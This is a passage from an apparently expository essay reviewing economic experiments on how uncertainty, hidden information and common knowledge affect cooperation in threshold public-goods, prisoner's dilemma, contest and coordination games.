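If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra €1 chip raises the chance of reaching it by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and the chip pays each of them another 5 cents, so the buyer gets back 20 cents while the group as a whole gets €2. The group does best to buy all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30, but no player has a reason to buy the €1 chips. Without them, the group can't get past 100 chips, and below that level even a 10-cent chip returns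 only 5 cents to its buyer, so the only equilibrium is to buy nothing.

Of the 20 groups with a known target, 18 avoided the loss. With an unknown target, the loss was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. If the loss were equally likely to be €10 or €20, for example, a player who held back a chip would still lose €15 on average to save 95 cents.

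### The dividing line

If the possible targets cover a range of R chips, an extra €1 chip returns 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds the chip's price only if R is below about 15.8, so players have a private reason to complete the full contribution only when the range is narrower than that. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150. Before buying, players made non-binding proposals for the group total and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

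| Possible targets | Return on an extra €1 chip | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 if it completes the target | Loss avoided in 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | Loss certainly avoided in 4, at least a 30% chance of avoiding it in the rest | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | Loss never avoided | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | Loss never avoided | 46% |
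| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding the loss | 18% |

No group succeeded once the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. Players facing the wider ranges still bought some chips, mostly the cheap ones. With the widest range, most players bought either none or exactly ten, and only two of 100 bought all 20.

A scientist who moderately improves such a group's knowledge may therefore do nothing to help it. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty but leaves players with the same incentive to defect.

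### When a wider range raises contributions

Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, a working paper behind a theory McBride published in 2006, studies players who each either contribute or don't. A player's contribution can be futile because the group will fall short anyway, redundant because the others have already reached the target, or pivotal, meaning that the group succeeds only with it. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of success to that player.

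*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) illustrates the theory with three cost-to-value ratios. For each ratio, the table shows how many of five players contribute in the best equilibrium. The target is the number of players who must contribute.

| Cost divided by value | Target is 3 | Target is 2, 3 or 4 | Target is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
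| 0.30 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the target is 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, the fourth contributor is pivotal one time in three. That is enough if the ratio is 0.30 but not if it is 0.45. With five possible targets, a contributor is pivotal one time in five, which is enough only in the bottom row. McBride proved that for a large class of probability distributions, more uncertainty raises equilibrium contributions when success is valuable enough and lowers them when it isn't.

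Higher contributions don't necessarily make the group better off. Suppose contributing costs 3 and success is worth 20 to each player, a ratio of 0.15. With a known target of 3, three players contribute and the group earns 100 − 9 = 91. With the widest range, all five contribute in case the target is higher, and the group earns 100 − 15 = 85.

But the informed group has a second equilibrium in which nobody contributes and everyone gets nothing, since one person can't reach a target of 3 alone. The widest range of possible targets removes this equilibrium. Whatever the other four do, a player's contribution has a one in five chance of deciding whether the group reaches the target, so it is worth 4 on average and costs 3. Everyone therefore contributes without needing to trust anyone. Knowing the target is better on average only if informed players would reach the good equilibrium more than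 about 93% of the time. Private noise had a similar effect in the investment game, where it ruled out both the worst outcome and the best one.

McBride's theory and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In the chip game, the net cost of a €1 chip is €0.95 and success is worth €15, a ratio of 0.063. Each chip is pivotal with probability 0.1 when the range is 10 chips wide, which is above that ratio, and 0.01 when it is 100 wide, which is below it. Both models compare this probability with the ratio, and both predict that a narrow range should raise contributions, because players must buy 155 chips to be safe from a target between 145 and 155. Groups facing that range bought slightly more on average than those with a known target of 150, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

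McBride's 2010 experiment tested the theory more directly. Students in groups of five each chose whether to spend one token. Success was worth 3 tokens to each player in some sessions and 6 in others, and the target number of contributions was either exactly 3 or equally likely to be any number in a range. The theory predicted that contributions would rise with each widening of the range when success was worth 6, and collapse when it was worth 3. Contributions often moved in the predicted direction, but not in every treatment. McBride described the support for the theory as moderate in 2004 but as weak in the published version.

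Before each choice, the students also estimated the probability that none, one, two, three or all four of the others would contribute. From these estimates McBride calculated how likely each student thought they were to be pivotal. Students were more likely to contribute when this probability was higher, but they didn't switch at the point that would have maximised their expected payoff. The theory seems to describe what people respond to better than how strongly they respond.

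The average size of the target also matters. In Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport's (2001) *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods with Uncertain Provision Threshold and Continuous Contribution*, players chose how much to give. Uncertainty raised contributions when the average target was low and lowered them when it was high, though the second effect wasn't statistically significant. At both levels, players who were more uncertain expected the others to give more. A model in which people follow a rule of fairness explained the results better than one in which they maximise expected utility. Most other early experiments that McBride reviews found that uncertainty lowered contributions.

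### Not knowing the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every target in the range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared this situation with what economists call ambiguity, where players know neither the target nor the odds. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the target, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

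One set of groups knew that the target was €120. A second set knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the third set, a participant in another room distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values, without knowing what they were for, and a draw from those balls set the target. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the distribution during the game.

| | Known target | Known odds | Unknown odds |
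|---|---|---|---|
| Average total given | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest group total | €120, €126 | €58, €122 | €26, €118 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The drop in the average total from €121 to €101 is about what perfect cooperation would produce, because €100 maximises the group's expected payoff when the odds are known. The more players give, the less money they have left to protect, so trying to reach the highest possible targets isn't worthwhile. A group that gives €100 has a 46% chance of success, and its members expect about €12 each, compared with €20 each in a group that knows the target. The groups were worse off mainly because they didn't know the target. Players who cared only about their own payoff would have given at most €40 between them.

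Unknown odds lowered contributions further and made them more erratic. Players' opening proposals were similar in all three treatments, at €122 to €124, but in the groups with unknown odds they were a poor guide to later contributions. First-round contributions were a much better guide. The group that ended with €26 had given €6 in the first round, while the one that ended with €118 had given €14. Afterwards, 40% of players with unknown odds said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 25% of those with known odds and 3% of those who knew the target. Uncertainty about the target makes people depend more on one another's early behaviour, so groups that start badly don't recover.

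### Warnings that arrive halfway

If narrowing the range helps, scientists might restore cooperation by detecting an approaching tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did not test this, because the range stayed fixed for each group. A real warning would reach a group that had already been uncertain for some time, perhaps after cooperation had broken down.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 participants play almost the same ten-round game that Dannenberg and colleagues used, but in dollars. Three sets of groups started with a target between $0 and $240. Before round 6, two of these sets received a surprise announcement that narrowed the range.

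| | Target known to be $120 | $0 to $240 throughout | Narrowed to $84 to $156 | Narrowed to $108 to $132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total given | $119 | $101 | $109 | $124 |
| Groups that gave at least $120 | 90% | 30% | 40% | 70% |

The wide warning made no significant difference. The narrow warning raised second-half contributions to about the level of the groups that knew the target, despite the uncertainty at the start. This increase is statistically significant, but the difference between 30% and 70% is not, with only ten groups per treatment.

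Groups given the narrow warning still ran a substantial risk of failure. A total of $132, or $22 per player, would have made a group safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Groups gave $124 on average, close to the $125 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated for players who each maximise their own expected payoff. A total of $125 leaves a 30% chance of failure.

People may also learn from a warning that the danger is closer than they thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Some groups faced a low target, either known to be 100 tokens or equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. Others faced a high target, either known to be 150 or between 100 and 200. Two more sets of groups started with the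 range of 50 to 150. Halfway through, one set learned that the target was between 135 and 165, and the other that it was between 145 and 155.

At the low target, uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions. One reason is that the best total for the group is higher under uncertainty (119 tokens instead of 100), and groups gave closer to this amount than to the 66 that self-interested players would give. But a group that gives 100 tokens to meet a known target of 100 keeps the other 100, while a group that gives 100 when the target is between 50 and 150 succeeds half the time and keeps 55 on average. A researcher who measured only contributions would miss this loss of almost half the group's earnings.

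At the high target, uncertainty did reduce contributions, and the share of groups that gave at least 150 tokens fell from 64% to 28%. Over a third of the informed groups also failed, although groups with known targets had usually succeeded in earlier experiments. A target of 150 leaves less to gain from cooperating. If every player gives an equal share, each ends up with 10 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody gives. At the low target, the figures are 20 and 4.

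The warnings raised contributions sharply. All the groups that received the more precise warning gave at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of groups that never received a warning. But only 28% and 36% of groups under the two warnings gave 150, hardly better than the 28% of groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start. When the warnings came, groups had five rounds left and could give at most 100 tokens more.

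Barrett and Dannenberg add that warnings can be false alarms or fail to appear before a system tips. An uncertain danger still seems more useful than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing no threshold.

### Buying information about the target

In all these experiments, the experimenters decided what players knew. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) instead let players buy a private signal about the target that was right 90% of the time. Two players each had 10 tokens and could give 0, 5 or 10. The target was equally likely to be 10 or 20, and reaching it paid each player 15.

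Players who know that the target is 20 face a stag hunt, because they succeed only if both give their full 10. If they don't know the target, giving the full 10 is never a player's best choice. Even when the other player gives 10, a player expects 17.5 from giving nothing and 15 from giving 10. In the best equilibrium, each player gives 5, the pair reaches the target half the time, and each earns 12.5 on average.

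If both players buy a signal, they can each give 5 tokens after a low signal and 10 after a high one. A player with a high signal is 90% sure that the target is 20 and 82% sure that the other player's signal is also high, so it is worth risking all 10 tokens. The pair succeeds 90.5% of the time, and each player expects about 16, before paying for the signal. In another equilibrium, both give nothing after a high signal and succeed only 40.5% of the time, less often than a pair without signals. They still earn slightly more than that pair, about 13.6 each, because they save their tokens when the target is likely to be out of reach.

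In the laboratory, pairs succeeded 27% of the time without signals and 39% when they could buy signals privately. When each player could also see whether the other had bought a signal, but not what it was, success rose to 50%. About as many players bought signals when purchases were visible as when they were private. The increase came mostly from pairs in which both players bought a signal. These pairs succeeded 69% of the time when purchases were visible and 54% when they were private. Buyers gave more when they could see that the other player was informed and less when they could see that the other wasn't.

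A visible purchase thus helped solve the problems of trust and the unknown target. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports consistent results from two preregistered experiments with 4,111 participants, in which cooperation was higher when the target was common knowledge in the group.

The option to buy information doesn't always help. Stangenberg and Xu cite an experiment by Deb and co-authors in which members of groups of four faced different risks. Buying information about the target made these groups less successful, partly because players didn't revise their beliefs enough.

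### Simulated populations that can buy and share

Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, study how information buying changes when successful rules spread by imitation. In their model, a population of 100 forms random groups of eight. Each player has an endowment of 1, and cooperating costs 0.1. If fewer than M members cooperate, everyone loses their remaining endowment with probability r. M is a random number from 0 to 8. In one version every value is equally likely, and in the others middle, low or high values are more likely.

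Some players always cooperate and some always defect. The others pay to learn M. One type then cooperates only if M is at least 4, and the other only if M is below 4.

When all nine values of M are equally likely, a contribution is pivotal one time in nine whatever the others do (in McBride's example it was one time in five). Without information, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if r is above 0.9. When players can buy information for 0.01, roughly 30% to 50% of the population buys it, and groups succeed more often at almost every level of risk and with all four distributions of M. When information costs 0.1, as much as cooperating, few players buy it and groups succeed less often than if it weren't for sale.

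The price matters because information can never be worth more to a player than the cost of cooperating. A player who doesn't know M can always cooperate, so learning M can save them at most the cost of contributions not worth making. Suppose r is 0.8, cooperating costs 0.1, and M is equally likely to be a number at which the player is pivotal 30% of the time or one at which they are never pivotal. Cooperating gains 0.14 on average in the first case (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.1) and loses 0.1 in the second. Always cooperating therefore gains 0.02 on average, while cooperating only in the first case gains 0.07, so knowing M is worth 0.05, half the cost of cooperating.

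Despite the greater success, average payoffs stayed close to those of a population without information, except when all values of M were equally likely, because the extra cooperation and the information both had a cost. Players who bought information also used it badly. They considered whether the target was high or low instead of whether their own contribution was likely to be pivotal, and they earned less than they would have from the best uninformed choice, even before paying for the information. Their contributions mattered more jointly than individually. At the risk levels where they mattered most, 48% to 96% of successful groups, depending on the distribution of M, would have failed without the members who acted on information.

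Sharing helps more, especially when high targets are likely. If a buyer tells the whole group what M is, one purchase can coordinate everyone, and cooperation takes hold at lower risk. Sharing also creates a new dilemma, because each player would prefer someone else to pay. Some players learn to rely on buyers, and defect if nobody in their group has bought. They earn more than the buyers at low risk but less at higher risk, because they are sometimes left without information when it is needed.

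### Noise and falsehood

Fernández Domingos and colleagues then placed the players on a network, where buyers tell their neighbours the value of M and listeners who act on the information pass it on. Each player believes the first message to arrive. Relaying generally raised success, though fewer players paid for information.

Adding random errors each time a message was passed on did no significant harm, and moderate noise even raised success when all values of M were equally likely. Some listeners overestimated the target and others underestimated it, so the errors in their behaviour largely cancelled out.

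The false sources did harm because their errors all went in one direction: they always reported that M was 0, meaning that nobody needed to contribute. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared them with silent players who never contributed, to separate the effect of the lie from that of the liar's own defection. When high targets were likely and every player had seven neighbours, 20 silent defectors among the 100 players lowered the success rate from 81% to 41%, and 20 liars lowered it to 12%. On networks where a few players have many connections, lies that started from those players did 1.5 to 3 times as much damage as lies from randomly chosen players.

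Success recovered once the liars were gone, within about 20 generations if there had been one liar and within 5,000 if there had been 20. Lies mainly affected the liars' direct neighbours, and they changed the behaviour only of players who relied on others for information. They reached 35% of the population when fewer than 5% of players bought information, but 6% when more than 15% did. Buying information therefore protects other players too, so a group has a reason to subsidise it even when it costs more than it is worth to the buyer.

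The model makes it unusually easy to deceive listeners because they never learn to distrust a source that has misled them. It also includes only reassuring lies. Under the same rules, a false report that M was 8 would lead the players who rely on others to cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't, which would lower their own payoffs but might benefit the group.

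## Experiments that hide payoffs, the other's choice or the length of play

In the threshold experiments, groups that didn't know their target usually did worse, but hiding other facts can help. One experiment tested this in a game where players could reach cooperation by following win-continue, lose-reverse, the rule that led two uninformed firms to collude.

### A curve of missed profits

Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, had pairs of people in Berlin play the same game 600 times, with eight seconds per period. Each player moved a slider to choose an action between 0.1 and 6. The payoffs match those of a contest in which two players divide a prize of 6 cents in proportion to their actions, pay 0.5 cents per unit of action and receive another 0.5 cents whatever they do. If both choose 0.1, each gets half the prize and earns 3.45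 cents. If both choose 6, each still gets half the prize but earns 0.5 cents. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both choose 3 and earn 2 cents.

Nobody told the players this formula. They knew only that the payoffs depended on both choices, worked the same way for both players and would not change. After every period, all players saw both actions and both payoffs, which is more than the firms in the theory could see. Players in 18 of the 36 pairs also saw a curve of what they would have earned from every other action, given their partner's action that period. The table shows the average action, and lower numbers mean more cooperation.

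| Periods | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| 26–300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 301–600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

Over the last 300 periods, median earnings were €9.56 without the curve and €6.01 with it. Players would have earned €6 by playing the Nash equilibrium throughout and €10.35 by cooperating fully.

The players without the curve did worse at first because they copied partners who earned more. In this game the player with the higher action always earns more than the partner. If both are at 3 and one moves to 4, that player's payoff falls from 2 cents to 1.93, but the partner's falls to 1.57. A partner who imitates the higher earner then moves up to 4 as well, and if this continues, both end up at 6. In the first 25 periods, players without the curve who changed their action were 42 percentage points more likely to raise it if their partner's had been higher.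 Players with the curve didn't imitate in this way but moved towards the action that would have paid best, and soon reached about 3.

Imitation earned so little that the players without the curve gave it up. They began to follow their partners down as well as up, and to keep moving in any direction that had raised their profit. When two players move down together, each earns another 0.05 cents for every step of 0.1, so they have a reason to continue. A pair with the curve that had settled at 3 had no such reason, because each player could see that no other action would have earned more. If such a pair had reached full cooperation, each player would have seen from the curve that an action of 1 would have earned 5.45 cents instead of 3.45. That switch would have cut the partner's payoff to 1 cent.

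Huck and colleagues conclude that people find it easier to drop a rule of thumb that does badly than one that does fairly well. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in cooperation. Players without the curve followed win-continue, lose-reverse to some extent, and players with it showed no clear sign of doing so, but the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. The main result held in runs of 1,200 four-second periods and 2,400 two-second periods, although pairs with the curve then cooperated slightly more.

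Earlier experiments had suggested that payoff information helps sellers collude. Huck, Normann and Oechssler reported in 1999 that markets became less competitive when people knew more about demand and costs, and more competitive when they knew more about their rivals' outputs and profits. Those markets had four firms and ran for far fewer periods. The 2017 results agree with the 1999 findings for the first 25 periods, when the pairs without the curve competed harder. In 2015, Friedman, Huck, Oprea and Weidenholzer gave players no payoff formula, let them play for much longer, and found that early competition gave way to collusion. In both long experiments, the first 25 periods were a misleading guide to the final outcome.

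Each player in the 2017 experiment had only one partner and could see every move that partner made. Huck and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory may also learn from other groups or choose their partners. Their experiment doesn't show how much either of these would change the results.

### Vague words about unequal payoffs

Knowing exact payoffs can also make coordination harder when players want to coordinate but disagree about how. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked pairs to choose between two Chicago buildings, the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T building. When a match paid each player 5 at either building, both chose the Sears Tower 81% of the time. When one player got 5.1 at the Sears Tower and the other got 5.1 at the AT&T building, both chose the Sears Tower only 36% of the time. The Sears Tower is a focal point, an option that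 stands out for reasons unrelated to payoffs, and a 2% difference in payoffs was enough to make many people neglect it. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, differences this small led to less coordination in some games than random choice would produce.

Agranov and Schotter, in *Ignorance is bliss*, tested whether an announcer could restore the focal point by being vague. Their subjects were 279 students at New York University. Players chose between the Empire State Building and a much less well-known New York building. Their payoffs depended on a number x, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. When x was below 4, they earned nothing unless they chose the same building.

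| x | Both choose Empire State | Both choose AXA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 8 | 8, 5 |
| 2 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| 3 | 13, 10 | 10, 13 |
| Average of the three | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |

When x was 4, the players had no conflict and could earn 25 each by going to different buildings, with a particular player at each. When x was below 4 and the players knew only that, they could expect 9 each at either building, as if x were 2. The same averaging removed the temptation to defect in the one-shot game with two states, but here it removes a disagreement about which equilibrium is better.

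In most treatments a computer made the announcement. Players met a new partner every round and played 20 rounds with each kind of announcement.

| Announcement | Both chose Empire State |
|---|---|
| x is 1 | 33% |
| x is 3 | 41% |
| x is 2 | 81% |
| x is 1, 2 or 3 | 69% |
| x is low | 61% |

By the last five rounds, the figure had risen to 78% for "1, 2 or 3" and to 74% for "low", a word whose meaning the players had to work out for themselves. When x was below 4, pairs earned an average of about 11 points per round with exact announcements and about 13 with "1, 2 or 3".

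Vague wording alone did not help. Agranov and Schotter repeated the treatment with the word "low" after replacing the value 2 with 1.5. This made the average payoffs at the Empire State Building unequal, at 8.33 for one player and 8.83 for the other, and both players chose it only 43% of the time. The method therefore works only if it hides the inequality completely.

In two further treatments, students acted as announcers and earned whatever the two players earned together. Half of the 34 announcers that Agranov and Schotter could classify hid the unequal payoffs. Nine of them did so by announcing that x was 2 whenever it was below 4. This was usually false, but the players saw the true number after each round and could learn what the announcement meant. Announcers who hid the payoffs earned an average of 449 tokens over 20 rounds, compared with 375 for those who revealed them. Many of those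 who hid them had started by telling the truth and changed after their players failed to coordinate. The announcers who kept telling the truth tended to have players who coordinated better at the start, so the difference in earnings probably isn't due to luck in the players they were given.

### Not knowing what the other player chose

A player who would defect if the other player cooperated, and would also defect if the other player defected, should defect without knowing the other's choice. This is the sure-thing principle. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people violate it in a prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they had learned that the other had defected, 16% when they had learned that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other's choice. If the uninformed players had thought about each case separately,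 their cooperation rate should have fallen between 3% and 16%.

The difference affects what a pair earns. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), two players who each cooperate 37% of the time earn an average of 1.97 each. If one of them first learns the other's choice and responds at the rates Shafir and Tversky found, the average falls to 1.61, because the informed player usually defects when the other has cooperated.

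Shafir and Tversky offered two explanations. The first concerns a player's reasons for defecting. A player who knows that the other has defected can defect to avoid being exploited, and one who knows that the other has cooperated can defect to take the larger payoff. In a companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), they suggest that someone who doesn't know what has happened lacks a clear reason of either kind and is reluctant to think through both possibilities. They report that people's choices follow the sure-thing principle once they become aware of what they would prefer in each case. The second explanation is quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if cooperating would make the other player cooperate, though they would deny believing this.

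The uncertain version may also simply be harder to work out. Croson (1999) tested this in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* and concluded that complexity plays no role, but the games were not social dilemmas. More recently, modellers have reproduced the pattern with players who judge each action by a small sample of imagined outcomes instead of calculating an average. If they are right, the extra cooperation comes from limited calculation, and magical thinking isn't needed to explain it.

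The effect has appeared in later experiments, but its size varies. Croson found it when players guessed the other's choice instead of being told it. Shu Li and John Taplin repeated the original comparison in 2002, and Jerome Busemeyer and co-authors did so in 2006.

| Cooperation rate | Told the other defected | Told the other cooperated | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| 2002 | 17% | 34% | 40% |
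| 2006 | 9% | 16% | 34% |

In the 2002 experiment, uninformed players cooperated only 6 percentage points more often than players who knew that the other had cooperated, which gives little support to the idea that hiding choices makes people cooperate. Even the larger gaps might disappear in practice if someone asked the players to consider both of the other's possible choices. A player who did so would defect, so the pair benefits only while its members don't think the problem through.

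### Choosing not to know when the game will end

In theory, players can sustain cooperation if they don't know which round is the last. Bruttel and colleagues had 384 students in Jena play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for between 7 and 17 rounds, and each player could find out the exact number for free before the first round. On average, 22% chose not to know. The share ranged from 10% to 33% depending on the player's role, their experience and what they would learn about the other's decision.

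Since most people wanted the information, few pairs lacked it on both sides. They made up about 4% of pairs in the first game and 6% in the second, not counting roughly a tenth that Bruttel and colleagues couldn't classify. The cooperation rates at the end of the game were:

| Who knew the length | Next-to-last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
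| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

When only one player knew how long the game would last, that player usually took advantage of this in the last round. Pairs in which neither player knew cooperated more than the others in the first round, but their cooperation fell faster. After round 4 they cooperated less than the informed pairs, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Over the whole game, they earned no more than the informed pairs.

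Bruttel and colleagues think the uninformed players grew anxious about being exploited, since any round from the seventh on could be the last. Knowing that the other player had also chosen ignorance may have helped. Pairs with this knowledge cooperated 56% of the time over the first seven rounds, compared with 37% for pairs without it. But the 56% figure comes from only a handful of pairs, and the difference isn't significant after accounting for other factors. The pairs also weren't random samples. People who prefer not to know may be more trusting to begin with, so the high cooperation in the first round could reflect who chose ignorance instead of what ignorance did to them.

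Some people respond to an unknown ending by trying to guess it. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that cooperated until they defected and then defected for good. Players knew the computer's strategy but not when play would stop. If the chance of another round is always the same, a player who has not yet defected faces the same problem in every round and has no reason to start defecting. Only 1–3% of players were perfectly consistent with rational choice, and a substantial minority gambled on when play would stop. A player who defects in what they expect to be the last round can end cooperation long before play stops.

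### Experiments in which knowledge helped

Hiding information helped most in the contest and in the choice between buildings. In many coordination games, players do better when they know more, especially when they know what others know. Thomas and colleagues (2014) compared private, shared and common knowledge in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

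In one scenario, a baker can make dinner rolls for a small certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns pay only if the butcher makes hot dogs, which the butcher will do only if the price is high enough. This is a stag hunt in which the price has to be right for the stag to be worth hunting. Participants played the baker, and the information about the price reached them in different ways. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives the results:

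| How the baker learned the price | Chose hot dog buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told the baker, who didn't know whether the butcher had heard | About 10% |
| A messenger told both, but one or both couldn't be sure how much the other knew | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker told everyone | About 90% |

In the email game, perfect reasoners never hunt the stag, however many messages get through. Here, roughly half of the people took the risk after one or two messages, more than the theory predicts but far fewer than took it after hearing the loudspeaker. The difference between the second and third rows is striking because in both cases the baker knew the price and knew that the butcher knew it.

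De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied how people judge whether something is common knowledge, given that nobody can hold an endless list of beliefs in mind. Participants read about or watched an event with two witnesses, and rated how confident they were that each knew what the other knew. When a car crash or similar event happened in full view of both, confidence was 76% for two layers of knowledge and 73% for six. In the second study, 89.5% of participants accepted a claim with 18 layers about a public event, compared with 17.5% when each witness had seen the event without the other's knowledge. People seem to treat a public event as known to everyone without working through the layers.

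The 17.5% are making a mistake that can lower their payoffs. In another two-person game, players needed common knowledge of one fact to coordinate on the highest payoff, but the rules prevented them from having it. Players with only a few layers of shared knowledge acted as if they had common knowledge and were penalized. Such overconfidence can help hunters who would otherwise never set out, so whether it is good for a group depends on how often the others make the same mistake.

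Knowing other people's past choices helps groups escape a bad equilibrium. Brandts and Cooper (2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) studied this in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* with 39 groups of four students in Barcelona and Cleveland. Each group played a weakest-link game, in which the lowest contribution determines the result for everyone. Each student, as an employee, chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Employees lost 5 points for each hour they worked and received a bonus of 6 or 10 points for each hour worked by the group member who worked least.

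Every common effort level is an equilibrium, and the best is 40. With the lower bonus, an employee who raises their effort from 0 to 10 while everyone else is at 0 gains 10 points if the other three follow and loses 50 if any of them doesn't. To expect a gain, the employee must be more than 83% sure that all three will follow. With the higher bonus, the possible gain is 50 points, and the employee only needs to be more than 50% sure.

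Nineteen groups started with the lower bonus, and their effort was typically low. When the bonus rose after ten rounds, many employees in all the groups immediately worked harder. Effort kept rising in groups where employees could see all four effort levels, as the slower ones followed the others, but the increase faded in groups where they saw only the lowest. An employee who has raised their effort to 40 and sees a minimum of 0 can't tell whether one colleague is holding the group back or all three are. Employees whose effort was above the minimum tended to cut it in the following round, and the average cut was 75% larger when they could see only the minimum.

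The other groups started with the higher bonus and later had it reduced. Over the first ten rounds, their effort held largely steady when employees could see everyone's choices and declined when they could see only the lowest. The extra feedback made no significant difference to how groups responded when the bonus fell, since groups that had coordinated usually stayed coordinated either way. Brandts and Cooper recommend that managers publicise failed attempts to improve things, because people who try need to know they are not alone.

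The evidence is less clear on whether it helps to know more about the subject of a coordination problem. Suppose two people must name the same German city without talking. Someone who has heard only of Berlin will name Berlin, while someone who knows fifty cities has to choose among them. Chuah, Hoffmann and Lee (2004), in *Coordination and Incomplete Information*, found that people who knew more of the alternatives coordinated less well. In an experiment published in 2019, by contrast, both specific and general knowledge were associated with success in four of five coordination problems, apparently because knowledgeable people were better at seeing which option stood out. Neither result shows that knowledge itself made the difference, since people who know more may also be better or worse at guessing what others will think.

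### Why the results differ

Koessler's (2000) survey of the theory, *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, finds that common knowledge is often necessary for coordination but can be harmful in cooperation and negotiation problems. Most of the experiments fit this pattern. Knowledge helped the bakers and the groups in the weakest-link game, and it hurt cooperation in the contest, in the prisoner's dilemma with a hidden choice and in the last round of the repeated game. Agranov and Schotter's game doesn't fit, because its players wanted to coordinate but did better without knowing the exact payoffs.

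The kind of game can't be the whole explanation, because the same information can help players in one game and hurt them in another, even when both games involve a conflict of interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who sees that the other has cooperated can exploit them. Agranov and Schotter cite an experiment by Andrew Muller and Asha Sadanand on the battle of the sexes, a coordination game like theirs when x is 1. Pairs coordinated 47% of the time when both moved at once. When the second player could see the first player's choice, pairs reached the first player's preferred equilibrium 87.5% of the time. The second player preferred a different meeting place but had no reason to go there after seeing where the first player had chosen to go.

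I think the best guide to the results is that information helps a group when a player who learns it does best by acting in a way that also suits the others. The loudspeaker led the baker to make buns, which the butcher needed. A player who learns that a round is the last does best to defect. Seeing the exact payoffs in Agranov and Schotter's game led each player to press for their own favourite building, which suited neither.

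Talking can cause a similar problem. In a battle of the sexes game studied by Russell Cooper and co-authors, pairs coordinated 48% of the time without communication, 95% when one player could announce a plan, and only 55% when both could. Two announcements contain more information than one, but players who want different things can announce different plans and be no closer to agreement.

Leaving things unsaid can also help in negotiation. In Steven Pinker's example, a driver hints at a bribe to a police officer. A dishonest officer understands and accepts, while an honest one can't prove anything and writes the ticket. The hint protects the driver and the dishonest officer at the expense of everyone who relies on the traffic laws. Pinker and James Lee tested how people read such hints, using stories in which a character makes a bribe, a threat or a sexual advance, either openly or indirectly.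 Readers were equally sure at every layer of what the two people knew about each other's thoughts when the character spoke openly, but became less sure with each added layer when the character spoke indirectly.

The rule doesn't explain the middle rounds in Bruttel and colleagues' experiment, where cooperation fell even though neither player had information to exploit. Not knowing when the game would end seems to have made the players doubt each other. Giving up information can reduce a group's temptation to defect, but it can also reduce some of the members' confidence in each other, and nobody has measured the two effects separately in that game.

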